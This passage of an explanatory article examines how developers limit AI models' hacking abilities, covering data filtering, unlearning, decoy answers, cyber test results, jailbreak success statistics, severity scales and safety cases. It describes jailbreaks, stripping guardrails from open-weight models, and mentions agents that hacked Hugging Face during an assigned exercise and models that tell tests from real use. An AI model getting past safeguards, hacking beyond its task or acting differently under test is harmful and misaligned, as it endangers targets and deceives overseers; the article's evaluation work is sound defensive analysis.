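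The decoys have no effect on prompt-based jailbreaks, because those don't alter the weights. The decoys could also mislead innocent people who download an altered copy without knowing about them. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have increased the danger, for example to someone following the procedure, compared with 1.3% of flawed outputs from undefended models. To protect such users, a developer would have to disclose the defence, which would also warn attackers.

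### Why hacking is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. In earlier studies, it did not reliably remove general tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is poorly suited to hacking, because hacking depends less on specialised facts than on ordinary programming and debugging skill.

Choosing what to remove is also harder than in biology, because security terms such as "injection" and "overflow" appear throughout ordinary programming manuals and bug reports. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that even outside programming, unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents can remove too much. Filtering individual words or passages is more precise, but it can't remove a skill that no particular passage teaches.

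A model may also learn to hack without training on text about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned to probe limits partly from rewards during training, and filtering text would not have prevented that.

Missing facts are also easier to replace. An agent with internet access can look up a software manual, a description of a known flaw or a published exploit, much as the filtered biology models used the abstracts they were given. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so a model that only repeats what it finds may add little danger. But a hacking agent can also adapt the published exploit and run it against a target.

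Attackers can also test a model's exploits on a private copy of the software, often within minutes. Russinovich's decoys, however, depend on the time, money and materials needed to test a chemical or biological procedure. If 90% of a model's exploits contained a hidden flaw and each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about ten attempts on average to get a working one. The same automatic test could supply correct examples for retraining, which are expensive to get in biology.

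The quiz results are therefore less reassuring for hacking than for biology. A model could lose the ability to answer any WMDP question about cyberattacks and still find a new flaw in software by reading its code.

### Claude models with less hacking practice

The most direct evidence on hacking skill comes from developers who tried to limit it while training large models. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of K3.1 Pro is the closest to a controlled experiment. The filtered version kept most of its exploit-writing skill. Anthropic has tried related approaches on its hosted models.

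In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training, ITPro reported. The blogger thezvi's summary of the test results, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, is that hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, even though the new model was more capable overall. The effort may have held hacking ability roughly level while other skills improved. To confirm that, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the intervention.

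Anthropic intentionally avoided training the next two models in the series on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. This is a weaker measure than filtering, because the training data may still include security texts. Anthropic tested both models with their safeguards off and compared them with Mythos 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits on ExploitBench (41 known browser flaws, repeated attempts) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
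| Firefox trials that ended in a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Open-source targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Full exploits on those open-source targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attack challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more informative because Anthropic avoided training either model on hacking tasks. Opus 5, one generation later, was still far better at writing exploits, which Anthropic attributes to its general improvement.

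Opus 5 found crashes about as often as Mythos 5 but turned fewer of them into exploits. One possible explanation is that practice matters more for exploitation than for discovery, so leaving it out delayed the more dangerous skill. Another is that Mythos 5 is the stronger model. The difference largely disappeared on UK AISI's cyber ranges, where the task is to get through a whole network. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, eight times out of ten, compared with once in ten attempts for Kimi K3. UK AISI judged this early version about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly secured networks.

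### Which copies each method can reach

| Method | When a developer can use it | Copies it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before or during training | Only the new model and copies of it |
| Unlearning | At any time after training | The host's own copy and later downloads of the new version |
| TAR, SEAM, ART and gradient sealing | After training, but before publishing the weights | Only copies of the treated version |
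| Decoy answers | Before the first publication of the weights | Only copies of the treated version, and only while no untreated version is public |

These methods, like a filter added later, don't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. An untreated copy would also defeat Russinovich's method completely, because the attacker could get correct answers from it.

Unlearning is the only way a host can reduce an existing model's ability after release. Anthropic could in principle apply it to Fable 5 and replace the version on its servers, as it replaced the filters in July. Customers could retrain the model to recover the ability only if Anthropic offered retraining as a service or somebody stole the weights. Even shallow unlearning might therefore be useful on a hosted model, as one more obstacle to jailbreaks.

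Removing a model's ability to find and exploit flaws would also hurt defenders, because the model could no longer help anyone test a repair. A classifier, by contrast, can make exceptions for verified users. O'Brien and colleagues propose a partial solution for hosted models. The provider filters hazardous knowledge out of the training data, then lets trusted users connect the model to a separate library that contains it. That might suit biology, where much of what the filtered model lacks is facts that a library can supply. For hacking, a provider would probably have to keep a second model with the ability intact for vetted users, and protect it from theft and misuse.

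## How to test a claim that a model is now completely safe

Nobody has yet shown how to remove hacking skill from a model while keeping it good at programming, so developers will keep adding guardrails and announcing that they work. Suppose a company announces, "We added guardrails that block 99% of attacks, so the model is now completely safe." The number is realistic. Anthropic reported over 99% for the filter it trained after the Amazon bypass, though that figure covered only one technique, and Anthropic never called Fable 5 completely safe.

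Taken literally, the announcement contradicts itself, because a model that helps one attacker in a hundred isn't completely safe. The guardrails might still be good, and the first question to ask the company is where the 99% comes from. Suppose it answers this and every later question honestly, and says that its own staff made 1,000 attempts to get past the new guardrails and ten succeeded.

### Safe from whom, and for which tasks

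"Attacks" could mean requests for malware, searches for unknown flaws or questions about chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. The invented company's staff asked only for working exploits, so the company has no evidence about whether its safeguards would stop someone who already has a password and wants help moving through a network.

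Developers often test safeguards with a novice in mind. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The state-backed group that used Claude in 2025 was nothing like that. Stopping novices is worthwhile, but a company that has tested only for novices can't say much about whether its safeguards would stop spies or organised criminals.

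Sometimes a model hacks without a malicious user asking it to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on an exercise their developers had set. Tests with malicious requests don't measure that risk, so the company would need to test separately how its model behaves when an honest task goes badly.

### Which copies the guardrails cover

A company may run several versions of one model, such as a public app, a version on another firm's cloud, a less restricted one for vetted customers and an unguarded one for its own researchers. New guardrails affect only the versions they are added to. If the invented company hosts its model, has not published the weights, and added the guardrails only to the public version, any other versions it runs would still lack them.

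If the company had published the weights, no filter on its servers could make the claim true. Clymer and colleagues' safety argument for a hosted model rests partly on the premise that the safeguards will stay in place, because nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. That premise is reasonable for a well-secured hosted model, but false for a downloadable one like Kimi K3. Theft of the weights would also undermine it, and UK AISI's principles leave protection against theft to a separate assessment.

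### What the model can do with its guardrails off

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability and arguing that safeguards control an ability it has. If the invented company could show that its model can't write exploits, the 99% figure would hardly matter. To show that, it would have to test a version without refusals or classifiers, using good tools and plenty of attempts. If it claimed to have trained the skill away, it would also have to test how easily the model could relearn it.

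A poor score on a hacking test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues warn that models are now more likely to tell tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose the company's model, with its guardrails off, writes working exploits for most of the flaws in a hard test. The company then depends on its guardrails, and each of the ten successes could have given a real attacker something useful.

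### Who tested it, and how hard they tried

A developer's staff know the system well, but they work for the people who want to release it. UK AISI recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review what the developer has gathered.

Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to his organisation's findings but dispute their severity. Confidentiality agreements can keep researchers from publishing what they find, and looking for harmful outputs may break a company's usage rules. FAR.AI tests models for many developers, so Gleave knows the problem first-hand, though he also has an interest in better terms for testers.

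Government testing doesn't certify that a model is safe either. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, reported that UK AISI did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe". A company that announces its model was "tested by UK AISI" tells the public very little unless it also says what the testers managed to do.

How hard the testers try matters as much as who they are. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the attackers they stand in for and have at least the same resources and information. The testers should own no shares in the developer and should be paid large sums for getting past the guardrails. The developer also shouldn't train the guardrails on the testers' attempts, except through the repairs it would make in normal operation. Otherwise the guardrails may come to fit those testers' habits.

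Such a test plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against hours of work for each tester. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). Readers would learn far more from a finding that testers got nothing useful in 50 hours and a third of what they wanted in 200 than from the figure "99%".

Another useful measure is how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts it at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers did not get through the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the conditions were identical, this is good evidence of a real difference between the models. For the latter two, though, the result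 shows only that these testers did not succeed with the effort they made.

The hypothetical company's staff worked for one week and used techniques they already knew. They also made the same 1,000 attempts on the old guardrails, and 300 succeeded. Without that comparison, the company couldn't show that the new guardrails were an improvement, because the old ones might also have blocked 99%.

### What the percentages imply

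Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with *n* failures, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers therefore need about 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the success rate is below 1%. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.15% for the private contest in which none of 2,000 submissions got past Fable 5's filters. Yet UK AISI needed only hours to get answers to single questions from the same model. The two results are consistent because the formula applies only to attempts like the ones in the test, and UK AISI's attempts were different.

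At a success rate of 1%, persistence pays off fairly quickly:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |

If the company bans an account after three attempts, an attacker has about a 3% chance of success with each account and needs 23 accounts for an even chance. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how hard it is to get a new account. If signing up requires only an email address, it might take minutes, but if every account requires a verified identity, most amateurs would probably give up.

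Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of account bans separately. The main testers keep their accounts, because real bans would interrupt the work, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks.

Success rates near 1% occur in practice. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, its estimates were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Gemini. The rates for hacking may differ.

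### Attackers who learn from failure

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers notice what failed and change it. They also reuse what worked.

Suppose the invented company's 1,000 attempts consisted of 100 techniques tried ten times each. The ten successes might have come from ten techniques that each worked once, or from a single technique that worked all ten times. In both cases, the company would report that 99% of attempts failed.

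In the second case, an attacker who keeps repeating a bad technique will never succeed, so the formula underestimates the guardrails. But an attacker who tries each technique in turn has an even chance of finding the good one within 50 attempts and is certain to find it within 100. After that, every attempt succeeds, so the three-attempt ban no longer helps because there are no failed attempts to count. If the attacker publishes the technique, everyone else can succeed on their first attempt.

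This happened with a real model, the Chinese DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In May 2026 FAR.AI found that a jailbreak already public for the previous version still worked on it. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject tested, including cyberattacks. An average over many techniques would have hidden the problem, since attackers needed only that one jailbreak. The invented company should therefore publish its results for each technique, without explaining how the techniques work.

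### Why refusal rates mislead

A developer can raise a model's refusal rate by testing it on easy questions. Most models refuse blunt requests for ransomware, so a test full of them mainly shows that the model recognises such requests. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, therefore also measures the resilience gap, the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under jailbreak attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an extreme case, with a gap of up to 99 percentage points in FAR.AI's test.

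The refusal rate can also be a poor measure of how much a model helped an attacker. If an attacker splits a job into 20 harmless-looking parts and the model refuses one, the refusal rate is 5%, but the model may have helped as much as one that refused none. A better measure is whether the attacker finished the job.

A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a downloaded model still has all its guardrails. In November 2026, Huang, Huang and colleagues reported in *Cleave* that altered open-weight models can help with cyberattacks while still refusing up to 99% of the harmful requests in routine safety checks.

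### What happens when a block fails

Since some attacks will succeed, the company should be able to explain how it would notice them, how quickly it could respond and what an attacker could do in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer keeps testing after release, pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they are cheap enough for a novice. If its risk estimate is on course to exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

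They chose a month somewhat arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit because each attacker still had a lot of work to do. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

Hacking can be faster still, as the ShinyHunters breaches showed, so a company would need to respond within hours or show that what gets through in the meantime is of little use.

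A company should respond more urgently to more severe jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid. It needs a scale to decide which jailbreaks are that severe.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after the relaunch of Fable 5. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale rates each jailbreak on four axes.

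| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Adds nothing to existing tools |
| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works almost at once, with little skill at prompting | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public, or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

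The sum of the scores determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical unknown flaw in common software, if the company had no quick way to fix it, or if it became more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

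The result of an assessment also depends on its date. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbroken model does the same thing in 2021 and today, but the capability gain has since fallen to zero, so the overall rating falls too.

By Anthropic's account, weaker models could match everything the Amazon bypass produced, so it would presumably also have been rated CJS-0. A shared scale might have focused the dispute with the government on the capability gain but wouldn't have settled it, because the two sides could still have disagreed about what else the technique might get the model to do.

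The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own rating system, which also grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

### If rivals catch up

A score that measures what a jailbroken model adds beyond other tools falls as rival models catch up, even if the danger doesn't. Log4Shell is a convenient example for Anthropic because defenders have had years to repair the flaw, so the danger really has fallen. If nobody had fixed a flaw and five rival models learned to find it, the capability gain from jailbreaking the first model would also fall to zero, but attackers would have six models to choose from.

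Each of the six developers could then truthfully argue that fixing its own jailbreak would change nothing, because attackers would switch to another model. But if all six fixed theirs, attackers would lose the ability. A rating of zero therefore correctly describes the effect of one company's fix but greatly understates the effect of all six. At a minimum, the comparison should count only what attackers can actually get from the other models, as with Moonshot's standard for open releases.

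0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite approach. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, gives a technique up to 10 points, including up to 2.5 for the share of vendors affected and up to 1.5 for the share of models, so a weakness that every company shares scores higher than one that affects a single company. This helps identify problems the whole industry needs to fix, but the score doesn't measure whether an attacker could have done the same thing without AI.

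There are good reasons to update the baseline over time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an advanced ability may become routine defensive practice, and a company that kept treating it as critical would waste effort and block defenders. The industry has not settled whether to update the baseline, and the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this an open question that might benefit from common practices.

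The objection is sound if people read the score as a measure of danger, but much weaker if a company uses it only to decide which jailbreak to fix first. Developers could answer most of the objection by publishing a second score, measured against the tools available on a fixed date, and noting whether defenders have since repaired the flaws involved. The relative score could then fall without leading people to think the danger had gone.

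### The written safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British Ministry of Defence already requires something similar for military equipment. To make a safety case for an AI model, a developer has to connect a result such as "99% blocked" to a conclusion about harm.

UK AISI's principles describe five steps. The developer states its requirements, then lists its safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people out and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next, it collects evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough. UK AISI also suggests sharing the full justification with outsiders for criticism and publishing a version without the sensitive parts.

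Clymer and colleagues work through an example. Their developer has to show that:

- the model can't add serious risk except by helping novices along one known route to harm;
- the test requests represent what those novices would ask for, and the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones;
- the estimated risk is below a stated limit and would stay there long enough for the developer to react if the safeguards suddenly failed;
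- the safeguards will remain in place for as long as the model is in use.

To estimate the risk, they use

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded model and again with no model at all. The difference is the risk the model adds. Guardrails reduce it by adding hours of evasion to the attacker's work, so that more people give up before they succeed.

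In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 novices make a serious attempt each year, each success causes $1 million of damage, and everyone who works long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Time needed | Novices who last that long | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 weeks | 1% | $1 million |
| Model without guardrails | 4 weeks | 30% | $30 million |
| Model with guardrails | 12 weeks | 5% | $5 million |

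The unguarded model adds $29 million of damage a year and the guarded one adds $4 million. If the developer's limit is $5 million, the guarded model passes. But if 10% of novices would keep trying for 12 weeks, the added damage rises to $9 million and the model fails. Nobody can measure very well how long novices would keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

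The paper also acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false and recommends cautious estimates to compensate. One such assumption is that attempts at misuse are independent, which stops being true once attackers share a jailbreak. But an overly cautious method would keep raising false alarms, burdening developers for no benefit.

The method suits hacking less well than slow projects such as making a biological weapon. Hacking offers many routes to harm, so a short list of test requests can't easily represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks closest to harmless work, reasoning that an attacker who can't get help with those won't get help with worse ones. But in hacking, developers often allow those tasks on purpose. Anthropic, for example, lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code.

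Even so, a safety case makes it much easier to see what a developer has left out. The invented company has no limit for acceptable risk, and real companies have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds would let developers make transparent decisions about releasing a model. Without a threshold, a company can decide after the test that whatever it measured was good enough.

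### Public testing before an open release

A developer can't correct a bad safety case after releasing open weights, as it could with a hosted model, so the important tests have to come before release. One proposal is for developers to try to strip the guardrails from their own model before publishing it, and report how much effort that took and how dangerous the result was. If the guardrails came off easily and the model was very capable, the developer would limit or cancel the release. Outsiders would need more time to check the work than the four days between the government assessment of Kimi K3 and the publication of its weights.

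Such a test would cost little compared with training a large model, and it would replace vague assurances with a result that others could try to reproduce. It wouldn't make the released copies safer, and it depends on developers being willing to cancel a release they have already paid for.

FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards built entirely from defences that developers already use in their products. That makes it hard for a company to call the standard impractical. But many of those defences presumably run on a provider's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model would not have them.

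Governments have begun to test models too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, the White House decided not to publish the framework. If a developer announced that its model had passed, outsiders would not know what the tests involved.

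Some secrecy in testing is sensible. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and UK AISI planned from the start to keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, but both publish results. Under a public standard, testers could likewise keep their questions secret and publish how skilled they were, how much time and access they had, and how well they succeeded.

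### What the company could honestly announce

The invented company has better evidence than many real announcements offer. It ran the same attempts before and after the change, and the number of successes fell from 300 to 10. It also knows what its model can do without guardrails. But it has not used outside testers, tested the model against attackers who adapt, or estimated how much harm the remaining successes could cause. It also can't predict the success rate of future attacks without breaking down the ten successes by technique.

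The strongest claim it could support is: "For one week, our own staff used techniques we already knew to try to get working exploits from the public version of our hosted model. They succeeded in 300 in 1,000 attempts without our new guardrails and 10 in 1,000 with them. The model can still write exploits, and we don't yet know how well the guardrails will work against skilled attackers."
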